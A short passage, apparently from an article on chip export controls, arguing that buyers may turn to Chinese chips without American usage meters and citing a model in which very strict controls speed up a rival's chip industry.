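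Buyers may eventually be able to refuse metered chips. Governments can insist on meters now because so few companies make advanced chips, but China is spending heavily to build its own industry. Ansari describes a mathematical model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up a rival's chip development. If Chinese manufacturers offered good chips without American meters, countries that objected to foreign control, and anyone with something to hide, could buy those instead.
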